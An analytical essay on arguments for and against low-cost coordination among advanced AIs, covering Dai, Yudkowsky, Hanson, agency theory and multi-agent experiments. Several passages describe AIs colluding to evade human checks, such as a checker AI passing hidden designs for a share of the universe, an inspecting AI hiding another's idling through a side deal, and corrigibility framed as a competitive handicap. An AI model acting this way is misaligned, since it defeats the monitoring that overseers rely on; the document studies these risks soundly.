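# Skeptics of frictionless coordination among advanced AI agents

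## The claim that advanced AIs would cooperate at almost no cost

The claim of frictionless coordination is that advanced AI systems could reach and keep agreements with one another using almost no time or resources. It appears in writing about worlds where different companies or states have built several very capable AIs with different goals. People with different goals haggle, spy on each other, write contracts, sue and sometimes fight, and the time and resources this takes limit how much they can do together. Some writers on AI risk expect AIs to avoid most of this, and a few expect them to merge into a single agent.

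Safety proposals that set AIs to check each other's work fail if the checker and the checked can strike a deal. The broader hope that competition and law will restrain powerful AIs, as they restrain powerful firms, also depends on the AIs staying rivals. The critics who doubt that coordination among advanced AIs would be frictionless don't form a single school of thought, and they disagree about how much of the claim to reject.

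### Trade or merge

Wei Dai's *trade or merge?* (2008), a short post to the SL4 mailing list, gives an early and unusually clear version of the argument. Dai, a computer engineer, started from two corporations that want to cooperate, which they can do by trading or merging. If they trade, they pay for bargaining and for enforcing the contract, and they miss some good deals because each side knows things the other doesn't. Merging removes some of these costs but adds agency costs, the losses that arise when one party (the agent) acts for another (the principal) and their aims or information differ. In a corporation, the shareholders are the principals and the managers are their agents. A manager may slack off or expand the company for personal benefit, and the shareholders lose money to this behavior and also pay auditors to look for it.

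Two AIs face the same choice, Dai argued, but merging might suit them far better than it suits firms. They could build a third AI and hand it all their information and assets. The third AI would maximise a weighted average of their two utility functions, a utility function being a rule that gives each outcome a number, so that an agent prefers outcomes with higher numbers. If the originals have utility functions U₁ and U₂, the successor maximises

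w·U₁ + (1 − w)·U₂

where w is a weight between 0 and 1 that the two have agreed on.

A merged firm has agency costs because its managers have their own aims, so somebody has to watch them for as long as the firm exists. The successor AI would avoid these costs because it would have only the aims its makers gave it. Each maker would have to verify only once, during construction, that the new AI will pursue the agreed combination of their aims. Dai thought this looked much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running. If the analysis is correct, he wrote, any society of AIs may end up merging voluntarily into a singleton, a single agent with no rivals.

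Suppose the two AIs can jointly carry out one of three projects. The first is worth 10 to AI 1 and nothing to AI 2, the second is worth nothing to AI 1 and 10 to AI 2, and the third is worth 7 to each. A successor with the weight w set to 0.5 scores the projects at 5, 5 and 7. It picks the third, which gives each AI more than the 5 it would expect from a coin toss between the other two. The successor makes the same choice for any w between 0.3 and 0.7. Above 0.7, it picks AI 1's favourite, and AI 2 gets nothing. The two AIs therefore still have to settle who gets what when they agree on w, and Dai's post doesn't explain how they would reach that agreement.

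Dai also considered minds that can't merge but can modify themselves. A group of them could agree to adopt the same combined utility function, with a trusted third party verifying that each had done so. This process might stop short of a singleton, because once only two blocs remained, no third party would be left to verify the agreement. He also acknowledged that the argument seems to equate intelligence with optimisation, a view he had argued against. He suggested that an intelligence might first satisfy any goals that can't be framed as optimisation, then treat the rest as an optimisation problem.

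Dai returned to the idea eleven years later, with more confidence and a wider readership, in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019). He called it likely that AIs will coordinate "at lower cost and greater scale" than humans can, for example by merging. One of the two consequences he drew concerned an essay by the economist Robin Hanson, who had compared the coming of vastly capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. A retiree mostly needs the locals to be law-abiding, and if they apply the same law to him as to each other, he can expect to keep his property. Dai objected that AIs able to merge would have no use for law among themselves, so there would be no shared law to protect humans.

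The other consequence was for safety research. A corrigible AI, one that lets people shut it down or change how it works, seemingly could not merge with an AI that lacks this property or has it in a different form. If merging is a competitive advantage, making an AI corrigible puts it at a disadvantage. Dai gave this as a reason for his pessimism about particular approaches to safety.

### Twenty superintelligences

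In the revised text of his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), imagines a world with 20 superintelligences that have different utility functions, plus humanity. He writes that the "natural and obvious equilibrium" of such a world is for the 20 to cooperate with each other and leave humanity out. He argues that humans can't join because they would need to reason reliably about the code of a superintelligence.

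In Yudkowsky's example, people ask one AI, which secretly aims to make paperclips, to inspect the designs of a second AI, which secretly aims to make staples. The designer commits itself to share half the universe with any checker that lets its designs through. The checker verifies the commitment and passes the design, and the designer never has to find out the checker's goal. Yudkowsky also gives a simpler version for readers who dislike the decision theory. The designer hides in its blueprint the code for a new superintelligence, which a superhuman checker can see would divide the universe between the two of them. The new superintelligence plays the same role as Dai's third AI, but is hidden from the humans.

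One objection in the forum debates over this picture is that two AIs with unrelated plans for the whole universe are in a zero-sum contest, where whatever one gets the other loses. The reply is that conflict can destroy value for both. Suppose each AI values owning the universe at 1 and anything else at 0, and a fight between equals carries a 20% chance of ruining both. Fighting is then worth 0.4 to each, while a coin toss for ownership is worth 0.5. This reply seems right, but it does not answer the objector's further point that any coalition lasts only until one member grows strong enough to overpower the other.

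Detailed scenarios have since depicted this kind of cooperation. In *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), an American and a Chinese AI jointly create a successor. A follow-up, AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), starts with three American companies a month apart in the race. According to a reader's comment on the scenario, a superintelligence named Consensus-1 ends up policing a treaty that limits one AI to 25% of the resources of space and another to 50%. These stories are evidence only of what their writers find plausible.

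### Three claims that often run together

Writers on both sides slide between three statements:

1. Advanced AIs will coordinate more cheaply than humans do.
2. They will coordinate at almost no cost.
3. They will merge into one agent.

None of these guarantees the next. AIs could have half the transaction costs that humans do and still lose a great deal to them. If those costs were almost zero, the main reason to merge would disappear, since Dai's AIs merge because trading still has transaction costs. Agents can also act as one without merging. Yudkowsky writes that sufficiently intelligent agents can "probably behave as a single agent", and his checker example requires only that.

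Dai's title uses "low cost", not "no cost", but his conclusion about law depends on a stronger claim. If deals were only somewhat easier to make, AIs would still often need courts. Law becomes pointless among AIs only if merging is both easy and nearly complete.

The claim that AIs will coordinate more easily than humans has the best support, and it doesn't depend on AIs merging. In the discussion under Dai's 2019 post, a defender argued that AI designers can search a far larger range of possible minds than evolution did, that some of those minds will be much better at coordinating, and that competition will favour them. One commenter objected that evolution often rewards organisms that take the benefits of cooperation without contributing. The defender replied that he meant cooperation with some mechanism to ensure that it is mutual. Another commenter pointed out that the same reasoning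 would make AIs superhuman cheats. The reply was that they may well be superhuman at cheating humans, but they would be trying to cheat other AIs that are superhuman at catching it. Neither reply establishes how much easier coordination would become. If the abilities to deceive and to detect deception grow at the same pace, AIs could end up trusting each other about as much as people do now.

One commenter in the thread suggested that hunter-gatherers must have looked uncannily coordinated to a tiger, and farmers with a standing army must have looked that way to hunter-gatherers. European powers divided up much of the world while fighting each other constantly. The same commenter noted that these groups coordinated to the disadvantage of outsiders but never reached peace among themselves. The examples therefore support the claim that advanced AIs would coordinate more easily, but count somewhat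 against the claim that they would do so at almost no cost.

### Who gets what, and who keeps to it

An agreement can fail in bargaining or in enforcement. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, the political scientist James Fearon (1998) argued that states must first settle the terms of a deal and only then can begin to enforce it. There are always many ways to arrange an arms or trade treaty. Fearon likened the choice among them to a coordination game, in which the parties prefer any of several agreements to none but may rank the agreements differently. He likened enforcement, which is whatever makes the parties keep an agreement, to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by cheating whatever the other does, but both are worse off if both cheat than if neither does.

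Bargaining is hard partly because of private information, which one party knows and the other cannot observe, such as a party's strength or lowest acceptable price. Fearon (1995), writing on the causes of war, stressed that states also have an incentive to misrepresent what they know, because a state that admits to being weak gets worse terms.

Commenters on Dai's 2019 post disagreed about whether bargaining or enforcement holds humans back. One argued that people would cooperate more if they didn't have to decide how to split the proceeds, and that AIs would have to decide that too. A defender of the post blamed enforcement instead. In large companies, he said, everybody might gladly agree to stop the shirking, infighting and red tape, but nobody can enforce such an agreement. He gave academia as a second example, where universities get papers because they can easily reward people for publishing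 them but can't easily reward people for working on the most important problems.

When asked for cases where bargaining is the obstacle, the commenter gave the examples of two children fighting over a toy, a married couple arguing about the dishes, and war. He then partly conceded the point, saying that two sides should agree not to fight a war if both know who would win and each knows that the other knows. AIs, he added, may be better than humans at establishing this shared knowledge.

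The reply gave an example in which both countries know that A would conquer B with probability 0.9 and that the war would cost each side $1 trillion. They could save the money by rolling a ten-sided die instead, with nine faces for A. But if nobody can enforce the result, A attacks anyway when it loses the roll, which raises B's total chance of falling to 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99. B is therefore worse off for having agreed to the die. A also can't buy B's surrender by paying for B's lost 10% chance of avoiding conquest, because A can seize the payment after taking over.

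The example helps the defender because it shows a bargain failing without private information. It also shows how much his argument depends on enforcement. Merging enforces a deal because no partner remains who could break it once a successor AI holds all the assets. It helps much less with bargaining, since the parties still have to agree on w. AIs that can merge would therefore escape most of the human predicament if human cooperation fails mostly for lack of enforcement, but little of it if cooperation fails mostly over the split. The defender did suggest that AIs with direct access to their own utility functions could feed them into formal bargaining rules, though he added that he hadn't thought about it much. The two problems also interact, as Fearon stressed, so progress on one may change the other.

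### What each critic denies

Hanson rejects more of this position than the other skeptics do. In 2019 he called it implausible on its face that AI would be vastly better at coordination, and a participant in the thread quoted him as holding that even agents with perfectly matched values can coordinate badly. In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, Hanson (2022) described Yudkowsky as claiming, "quite implausibly I think", that all advanced AIs would merge into a single system and so defeat the checks that competition provides. This description conflates two of the three claims, since Yudkowsky's 20 superintelligences can cooperate without merging. Hanson's disagreement still applies to cooperation between separate AIs, because his own case for calm relies on AIs competing with one another, and a cartel would end that competition just as a merger would.

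One commenter on Dai's post doubted even that AIs would coordinate more easily than humans. The commenter argued that humans' bodies make it hard for them to hide from punishment, while a program that can copy itself anywhere could break a promise and disappear. AIs may also be harder for each other to predict, because they may differ from each other more than humans do. The same commenter questioned whether AIs will have utility functions that anyone could write down and average. *AI 2027 Response*, a later forum post, raises a similar objection to the jointly built successor in *AI 2027*, arguing that a model's values are fused with its whole architecture and may take too long to extract in practice. It suggests that the two AIs might prefer to fight, or to sign a contract to eliminate one of them at random. That contract would itself need enforcing, so this alternative to merging still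 assumes a good deal of easy coordination.

Matthew Barnett, who writes on AI forecasting, grants that some AIs will eventually coordinate much better than humans do. He denies that this ability will arrive all at once or come automatically with intelligence. He expects people to hand over control of the world when AIs coordinate only modestly better than humans, so humans won't have to solve the problem of flawless coordination, if it ever comes. One reply to him was that sufficiently advanced AIs could still end up acting as a single agent, even if the ability grows gradually. That is true, and Barnett can accept it, since he and Yudkowsky disagree mostly about timing.

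Researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict involving AI, raise a different objection to the idea of nearly frictionless agreement. Torges (2021), in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, argued that worlds with several powerful AIs carry a distinct existential risk, a catastrophic failure of bargaining between them. Related work studies commitment races, in which each party gains by committing itself before it learns what the others have committed to. On Torges's account, aligning each AI with its owners would not be enough to remove the danger, because two AIs could serve their owners faithfully and still fail to agree. This argument is compatible with AIs usually reaching agreements more easily than people do, since a single failure between sufficiently powerful systems could be catastrophic.

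## Agency costs when AIs delegate to other AIs

Hanson called easy coordination among AIs implausible on its face, and Dai asked him what was wrong with merging as a way to achieve it. Dai thought the disagreement might go back to Hanson's remark that agents with identical values can still coordinate poorly. The remark puzzled Dai, who thought most coordination costs in the real world come from differences in values. Dai's view implies that an AI should lose almost nothing by delegating a task to another AI with the same goals, while Hanson's implies that it could lose a lot.

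Dai conceded that designers who select for the ability to coordinate might have to give up some of it for something else they valued, and that the winning designs might then coordinate little better than people do. But he wanted a specific reason to expect this. Specialisation could be one, because agents that know different things can do more for each other than agents that know the same things, but they also have more to explain to each other.

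### Same goals, different information

*Economic Theory of Teams* (1972), by Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner, covers the case Hanson had in mind. It studies groups whose members all want the same thing but know different things. Members have no reason to shirk or lie, but the team can still do worse than a single person who knew everything, because each member acts on only part of the information and sharing the rest takes time and effort.

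The forum essay *Real-World Coordination Problems are Usually Information Problems* gives the example of a car dealership. The marketing department advertises particular cars, but the salespeople don't know which ones, so a customer who calls about an advertised car causes confusion. The departments sit apart and rarely talk, so the information doesn't reach the salespeople even though nobody is hoarding it. Even if marketing sent over its list, somebody would have to put it into a form the salespeople could use.

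In a simple version of the problem, two agents who can't communicate try to meet at one of n points. If each picks a point at random, they meet with probability 1/n. With ten points, they fail nine times out of ten, even though they want the same thing.

People usually do better than this by choosing a focal point, an option that stands out to both of them, such as the clock in a railway station. Bardsley and Ule's *Focal Points Revisited* treats this ability as well established but its explanation as unsettled. In their experiments, the most common behaviour fitted "team reasoning", in which each player asks what the pair should do and then does their part. It did not fit the rival explanation that each player makes the best reply to a partner who picks at random.

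AIs could use focal points too, or agree on a rule in advance. The forum post *Buridan's ass in coordination games* shows that even a rule agreed in advance can fail to coordinate them. Two players each choose X or Y. If both choose X, each gets 1. If both choose Y, each gets an amount they learn only after they stop talking. If they choose differently, they get nothing. Suppose they agree to choose X when Y is worth less than 1 and Y otherwise, but each sees the value of Y with a small, independent error. When Y is worth exactly 1, each is as likely to read it too high as too low, so they choose different options half the time.

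The loss from this depends on the size of the errors. Suppose Y is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 2, and each reading is off by up to 0.1 in either direction. Players who saw the value perfectly would average 1.25 a round, and these players average about 1.22. If their readings were ten times as precise, they would lose about a tenth as much.

So Hanson is right that shared values don't guarantee coordination. But team theory doesn't show that the losses among AIs would be large, and they would be small if the AIs could quickly tell each other everything relevant. Experiments with people also give Dai's side some support. In simple two-player games that Vincent Crawford and colleagues ran in 2008, when the players' payoffs differed by as little as two percent, they coordinated less often than they would have by choosing at random. The cues that help people with identical interests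 coordinate stopped working once there was a slight conflict over which outcome was better. Differences in values may therefore cause more trouble than they seem to, because they also make the information problem harder to solve.

### What hidden effort costs

If the agent's aims differ from the principal's, the agent can profit from what the principal doesn't see. Take a project worth 100 to the principal if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. It succeeds with probability 0.9 if the agent makes an effort, which costs the agent 10, and with probability 0.5 if the agent doesn't. The principal sees only whether the project succeeded. Suppose it pays w on success and nothing on failure. The agent makes the effort only if

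0.9w − 10 ≥ 0.5w

which means that w must be at least 25. The agent's expected pay is then 0.9 × 25 = 22.5. Its effort costs it 10, so it keeps 12.5 more than it needed to cover its costs. This is an agency rent, the extra pay an agent can extract because the principal can't see everything the agent knows or does. The principal expects 90 − 22.5 = 67.5, where it could have had 80 by paying only for the effort.

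Here the rent only moves money from one party to the other, but with a less valuable project the same problem destroys value. If success is worth 50, effort adds 20 to the project's expected value and costs 10, for a joint gain of 10. But a principal that pays enough to induce effort expects 45 − 22.5 = 22.5, while one that pays nothing and lets the agent idle expects 25. The principal therefore pays nothing, and the parties forgo the gain even though both reason perfectly. This happens whenever success is worth between 25 and 56.25.

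Monitoring reduces the rent. Suppose the principal can inspect the agent, catches it with probability m if it idles, and then pays it nothing. The principal never wrongly accuses an agent that works. The payment on success then needs to be only 10 / (0.4 + 0.5m).

| Chance of catching an idle agent | Payment on success | Expected pay | Agency rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25.0 | 22.5 | 12.5 |
| 25% | 19.0 | 17.1 | 7.1 |
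| 50% | 15.4 | 13.8 | 3.8 |
| 100% | 11.1 | 10.0 | 0 |

With perfect monitoring, the principal pays only for the agent's effort. Transparency therefore matters a great deal to people who expect cheap coordination. An AI that could show another AI its code, memory and reasoning could hide little of its effort, so it could demand little extra pay. Even imperfect transparency helps, since an inspection that catches half of all idling removes more than two-thirds of the rent. The cost of inspections is also an agency cost, even when the rent is zero.

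The rent also disappears if the agent can afford to lose money. Suppose it earns 12.5 if the project succeeds and loses 12.5 of its own money if the project fails. The gap between success and failure is still 25, so it still makes the effort, but its expected pay is only 10. An AI would need assets to accept these terms. Finally, an agent needs no bonus if it wants the project to succeed as much as the principal does and doesn't mind the effort. Dai's successor AI would be such an agent.

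### Whether smarter agents cost more

Hanson (2019) made his fullest use of this theory in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, an argument about people and AIs that responded to Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. Christiano had described a future in which AIs pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people really want, some AIs come to seek influence, and people gradually lose control. Hanson took this to mean that more capable AIs would extract so much more rent, and fail their principals so much more badly, that people would end up worse off. He thought it more plausible that rents and losses would grow roughly in proportion to the value of the work.

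Hanson wrote that economists haven't found smarter agents to be more of a problem, other things being equal. Their models usually assume perfectly rational agents and typically show limited and modest losses. He asked readers to imagine a rich twelve-year-old, perhaps a king or queen, who needs people to manage a fortune or a kingdom. He doubted that the child would be worse off for having more capable people to choose from.

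Hanson's observation counts against frictionless coordination among AIs that delegate to each other. The two parties in the example above calculate perfectly, yet the principal still pays a rent of 12.5 or gives up a worthwhile effort. Greater intelligence would remove these costs only if it made the AIs more transparent to each other, aligned their aims, or helped them find terms like the forfeit.

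Hanson also listed conditions that make agency problems worse, including hidden actions, noisy outcomes, impatience, agents who are hard to replace, and agents who can easily coordinate with each other. The last condition implies that agency problems would be worse with AIs that coordinate much better than people do. Hanson doesn't believe AIs will be vastly better at coordination, so this doesn't undermine his conclusion that the losses are modest. But somebody who accepts Dai's claim can't rely on that conclusion.

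The hidden-effort example shows how coordination between agents hurts the principal. If a second AI inspects the first and catches it every time it idles, a payment of 11.1 on success is enough to get honest work, and it leaves the first AI with nothing beyond its costs. But if the two make a side deal, the first AI idles, the second keeps quiet, and they have an expected 5.6 to share. To make honest work the better choice for the pair, the principal has to raise the payment to 25, which brings back the whole rent of 12.5.

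Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, answered Hanson with the history of real child rulers. Richard III, the "protector" of Edward V of England, took the boy's throne and probably had him killed. The Empress Dowager Cixi put the Guangxu Emperor of China under house arrest. Athitayawong, the ten-year-old king of Ayutthaya in present-day Thailand, lasted 36 days before his chief administrator deposed him. Armstrong argued that economists mostly study agents working under strong institutions that punish them if they go too far. He thought Hanson was assuming that institutions or rivals would restrain powerful AIs in the same way.

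Armstrong added that advisers have deposed plenty of adult rulers too. A commenter replied that if advisers deposed child and adult rulers equally often, that would be some evidence that a gap in ability doesn't make betrayal more likely. Armstrong didn't compare the two rates, but the objection doesn't affect his point about institutions. Another commenter noted that Hanson's claim about smarter agents could be true because nobody had modelled the question. If every agent in a model is perfectly rational, the model can't show what happens when agents become smarter.

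Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson reviewed the principal-agent literature in 2020 and consulted several economists who work on contracts. They found only two papers in which the principal was less rational than the agent. They also found that small changes in a model's assumptions can change its results, and that most models depend on the assumption that a legal system will enforce any contract. Hanson replied that people can complain about the assumptions of any theory. He had claimed only that those who think AI is radically different from other agents should have to argue for that view.

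Christiano told Carlier and Davidson that his scenario didn't need unusually high rents. AIs could collect ordinary rents for a long time and later use the influence they had bought, a possibility that agency models don't cover. In AI Impacts' earlier *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), Hanson recalled that Christiano had similarly denied describing an agency problem at all. This baffled Hanson, who had thought the agency problem was the whole point.

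Dai also joined this discussion and asked why competition between agents wouldn't eliminate the rents. Carlier and Davidson conceded that they had put the point too strongly, and changed their text to say that AIs *could* get some rents. They had already suggested that competition among AIs might be fierce, since copying an AI is much easier than training another worker. In the hidden-effort example, though, competition alone doesn't remove the rent. A rival may offer to do the job for 20 on success, but the principal knows that it would rather idle once hired at that price. Rivals can bid the rent away only if they can pay for the job up front or put their own assets at risk.

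The lack of models with a weak principal matters less when an AI delegates to another AI of about the same ability. The assumption about courts matters more, because the example works only if the agent can trust the principal to pay the bonus.

### Losses in teams with one owner

Companies now routinely run systems in which one AI hands out subtasks to others. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, argue that principal-agent theory from economics applies directly to these systems. The supervising AI can't see everything each sub-agent has read, because every model has its own context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at once. The supervisor also can't predict a sub-agent's behavior from its internal parameters, and it may see little or none of the sub-agent's reasoning.

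Hidden information of this kind creates an agency problem only if the sub-agent's goals also differ from the supervisor's. In their position paper, Rauba and colleagues support the claim about differing goals with experiments in which models deceived people or pursued goals of their own. These experiments don't measure how often such conflicts arise when one AI gives another an ordinary task. If the sub-agent has no conflicting goals, the supervisor faces the kind of problem that Marschak and Radner studied.

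Most of the losses that researchers have measured in AI teams look like the kind that can occur without conflicting goals. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, studied seven popular frameworks for running teams of language models on more than 200 tasks. The teams failed between 41% and 86.7% of the time, depending on the framework. The researchers identified 14 kinds of failure, including badly specified roles, agents ignoring what other agents told them, and poor checking of the final result. None of these requires an agent to have its own agenda. The study used models of the GPT-4o generation, so its failure rates are weak evidence about current systems.

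*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025), a larger and better controlled study, shows that the effect of teamwork depends heavily on the task. It compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 configurations, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The single agents and the teams had the same tools, prompts and computing budget. On financial analysis, a team with a central coordinator did 80.8% better than a single agent. On a planning task where each step depended on earlier ones, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse.

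Kim and colleagues describe a "coordination tax" on teams of agents. A single agent has the whole history of the task, while the members of a team have to compress what they know into messages and lose some of it. Checking one another's work also adds overhead, but it can be worth it. When agents worked independently and nobody checked their work before combining it, the team amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times under a central coordinator. Using a team also tended not to help once a single agent could already solve more than about 45% of a task.

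The study is good evidence of friction between agents that share a goal. But it also partly supports Dai, whose AIs merge to avoid such friction. If one agent plans far better than a team with the same resources, that is a reason to give the work to one agent. The study doesn't show that agents with different goals could agree on what that agent's goals should be.

Delegation also requires finding the right agent for the job. In a market, agents can bid for tasks, and a low bid is supposed to show that an agent can do the work cheaply. *MarketBench* (Fradkin and Krishnan, 2026) tested whether AIs can predict their own performance well enough for this to work. Six models, most of them from late 2025, were given 93 software problems and asked beforehand how likely they were to solve each one and how much text they would have to process. The models solved between 75.3% and 80.6% of the problems,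 but their average forecasts ranged from 61.4% to 92.9%. Forecasts from Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview were far too high, and those from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 were too low. All six models underestimated the amount of text, Gemini by a factor of about 30.

These errors also affected simulated auctions. Fradkin and Krishnan calculated the lowest price at which each model should accept a task, given its own forecasts and a $2 penalty for failure, and compared it with a random price limit between $0 and $1. GPT-5.2 estimated its average chance of success at 63.2%. At that confidence, the penalty alone raises its bid to about $1.16, above any possible limit. Its true success rate of 80.6% would have justified a bid of about $0.48 plus the cost of computing. GPT-5.2 won only 5.4% of its auctions and earned less than a cent per task, while a bidder that knew which problems it could solve would have earned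 38.5 cents.

Economists usually assume that an agent knows its own ability and hides it to get better terms, but GPT-5.2 got worse terms because its estimates of its own ability were wrong. Such errors waste opportunities without giving anyone a rent, and more accurate estimates should reduce the waste. When Fradkin and Krishnan gave each model a short summary of its past results, its forecasts improved, though the auction results barely changed.

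The researchers also let the six models bid for real work on 50 of the problems. The market solved 29 of them, compared with 24 for GPT-5.2 working alone in the same set-up, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When they ran the market again, it solved only 23, while a single model that assigned each problem to a worker solved 27. Gemini's overconfident bids had won it work that other models would have done better.

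A smaller test by one of the two researchers seems to support the opposite conclusion. In *Why Coase needs Hayek*, Krishnan (2026) wrote 15 tasks, five each in coding, reasoning and synthesis, and tried three ways of organising the work. A market of three models scored 7.2 out of 10 on average and cost $1.34 in total. A strong model working alone also scored 7.2, for $1.69. A central model that split up each task, sent the parts to three workers and then criticised and revised the result scored 6.7 and cost $5.33.

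The central model in this test had to break up the task and put the answers back together, a harder job than in *MarketBench*, where the central model only chose a worker for each whole problem. That difference may explain why central control did well in one test and badly in the other. Kim and colleagues would expect information to get lost when a model splits a task and recombines the answers.

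Fifteen tasks are too few to settle much, as Krishnan acknowledges. The market scored 7.1 on reasoning and the single model scored 5.1. With only five reasoning tasks, one problem that one side gets completely right and the other completely wrong can produce a gap of that size. The market was the only set-up to find the right answer to one probability problem. On coding, the market left 4 of its 15 runs without a worker.

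### Agents with different owners

The agents in these team experiments worked for a single operator. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, October 2026) comes closer to the problem Dai and Hanson were arguing about. It reports more than 2,500 runs in which agents acted for different people or organisations. Each agent had private documents and instructions and could reach the others only by sending messages. The models included Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In some of the 488 scenarios the agents had the same interests, and in others they were rivals, such as a buyer and a seller.

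The researchers found no case in which an agent checked another agent's factual claim against a source. Agents sometimes noticed a contradiction but did nothing useful about it. In one run, a merchant told a shopping agent that an item would be back in stock in 18 days. The shopping agent saw a warehouse list that showed units available, noted the conflict, and gave up on the purchase anyway.

Their negotiations also missed possible gains. In 73 of 175 valid contracts, different terms could have made at least one side better off without hurting the other. Negotiations with four agents scored lower than those with two. Shekkizhar and colleagues caution that their study shows what kinds of failure occur, not how common each kind is, so the 73 contracts don't give a general failure rate for AI negotiators.

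Few of these failures look like an agent enriching itself at its principal's expense. Buyers' agents routinely told sellers about their principals' private spending policies, giving away information that a self-interested agent would have used. In a dispute over a service failure, the two sides agreed on a $24,000 settlement that passed all ten checks on the outcome. The vendor's agent still scored only 4 out of 10 for its conduct because it had revealed confidential details about the cause of the failure, which harmed its principal and gained the agent nothing.

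More capable agents will probably make fewer mistakes like these, but it is less clear that agency costs will fall. Agents that believe whatever they are told do no monitoring, and they would have to start if they learned to be suspicious. In the experiments, agents checked one another's claims only when the rules of the exchange forced them to, for example through an automatic comparison that rejected files with mismatched numbers. A sealed-bid auction also kept deceptive buyers from winning, because the item went to the highest authorised bid. Somebody had designed those rules beforehand, and the agents could not get around them.

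## Merging two AIs into one and checking the result

A merger is supposed to supply rules that no agent can get around, because neither rival is left to break the deal. But while they are still rivals, the two AIs must agree on what their successor will pursue, build it, check that it will pursue that and nothing else, and hand over their assets. Dai's original proposal dealt mostly with checking the successor. Later debate has been at least as much about agreeing on its goals, because it isn't obvious what two AIs with different goals and beliefs should ask it to do.

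### Why a weighted sum

The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that a group has to use something like the formula w·U₁ + (1 − w)·U₂ if it meets a few conditions that look mild. The group and each of its members rank gambles by expected utility. When every member prefers one gamble to another, so does the group, and when every member is indifferent between them, the group is too. If everyone also agrees on the probabilities, the group's utility function must be a weighted sum of the members' utility functions. The theorem doesn't specify the weights.

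Two successive choices show why a successor should keep its weights fixed. Suppose it can first give AI 1 a benefit of 3 or AI 2 a benefit of 1, and can then give AI 1 a benefit of 1 or AI 2 a benefit of 3. If it tries to be fair by favouring AI 2 first and AI 1 second, each ends up with 1. With any fixed w between 0.25 and 0.75, it favours AI 1 first and AI 2 second, and each gets 3.

Stuart Armstrong had defended merged utility functions of this form, with an extra rule for breaking ties, and his defence came up in the discussion under Dai's 2019 post. One commenter had two doubts. The first was that multiplying an AI's utility function by ten leaves its behaviour unchanged but would make that function dominate the sum. The commenter accepted that Armstrong had dealt with this. The second was that one goal might prove much easier to achieve than the other, so the successor would ignore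 the harder one completely. The AIs couldn't reliably correct for this by tuning the weights beforehand, because chance events could decide which goal was easier. The commenter later partly changed their mind, and allowed that two AIs with the same starting beliefs and unlimited time to reason might settle on a weighted sum.

Dai himself had doubts about the formula. He noted that Armstrong's argument leaves out differences in priors (the beliefs an agent holds before it sees any evidence) and logical uncertainty (an agent's ignorance of what follows from things it already knows). He wasn't sure what form the merged utility function would take, or whether the merged AI would maximise expected utility at all. He had already posted two counterexamples to his own formula less than two months after he first proposed merging.

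### Paperclips, staples and a coin

In the first counterexample in Dai (2008), *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, one AI wants paperclips and another wants staples. Each gets a utility of 1 if at least 60% of the accessible universe becomes its favourite item, and 0 otherwise. At most one of them can succeed, and both fail if they fight a ruinous war or split the universe in half.

Suppose a successor that pursued only paperclips would reach 60% with probability 0.95, and one that pursued only staples would do so with probability 0.94. With equal weights, the paperclip plan scores 0.475 and the staple plan 0.47, so the successor makes paperclips and the staple AI gets nothing. The staple AI therefore refuses to merge, because it would have had a 40% chance of winning the fight between equals described earlier, which carried a 20% risk of ruining both.

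Changing the weights doesn't help. If w is above about 0.497, the successor makes only paperclips, and if w is below that, it makes only staples. At the exact threshold the successor is indifferent, so the weights don't determine what it makes.

A fair coin flip between the two plans would suit both AIs. The paperclip AI would expect 0.475 and the staple AI 0.47, and each figure beats the 0.4 from fighting. But a successor that maximises the weighted sum won't flip the coin. In standard theory the expected utility of a gamble is the average of the expected utilities of its branches, which here is

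0.5 × 0.475 + 0.5 × 0.47 = 0.4725

and that is less than the 0.475 from simply making paperclips. An average can never exceed the larger of the two numbers that go into it. An expected-utility maximiser therefore can't rank a coin flip above both of the sure options, which is exactly the ranking that the two AIs need their successor to have. Dai concluded that two "rational" AIs might refuse to merge into a rational AI but agree to merge into an "irrational" one.

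A participant in a later forum discussion suggested a simpler solution. Both AIs first give up their power, then somebody flips a coin that both trust, and then they build a successor with the winner's utility function rather than a mixture of the two. This successor is an ordinary maximiser and never has to prefer a gamble to any other option. The assets have to be out of both AIs' reach before the coin lands, because otherwise a stronger AI that lost could attack anyway, as the stronger country does in the earlier example of two countries that roll a die instead of fighting a war. Some trusted device therefore has to hold the assets for a while.

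The coin doesn't have to be fair either. An AI that would win a war 30% of the time should accept any coin that gives its goal a bit more than a 30% chance of success. The coin's bias then replaces w, and the AIs still have to agree on it. Dai's first counterexample therefore threatens merging less than it seems to. It shows that some mergers would be lotteries in which one of the two goals is lost for good, although the phrase "combined utility function" suggests that both would survive.

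### When the two disagree about the facts

Dai's second counterexample concerns beliefs. Two AIs find an alien safe with a combination lock. According to a plaque, they may try to open it the next day for $1 per attempt. Each AI values the contents at 3 and the best other use of a dollar at 2. Each is 90% sure it knows the combination, but they have different combinations in mind because they started from different priors.

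If they stay separate, each tries its own guess and expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, more than the dollar it could keep. If they merge into an AI that averages their beliefs, the new AI gives each guess a probability of 0.45. An attempt is worth 0.45 × 3 = 1.35, less than the dollar, so it tries neither. Both AIs can foresee this and refuse to merge.

At most one of the guesses can be right, and an outsider with no reason to trust either AI over the other would think the merged AI sensible. But the merger needs the two AIs' consent, not the outsider's.

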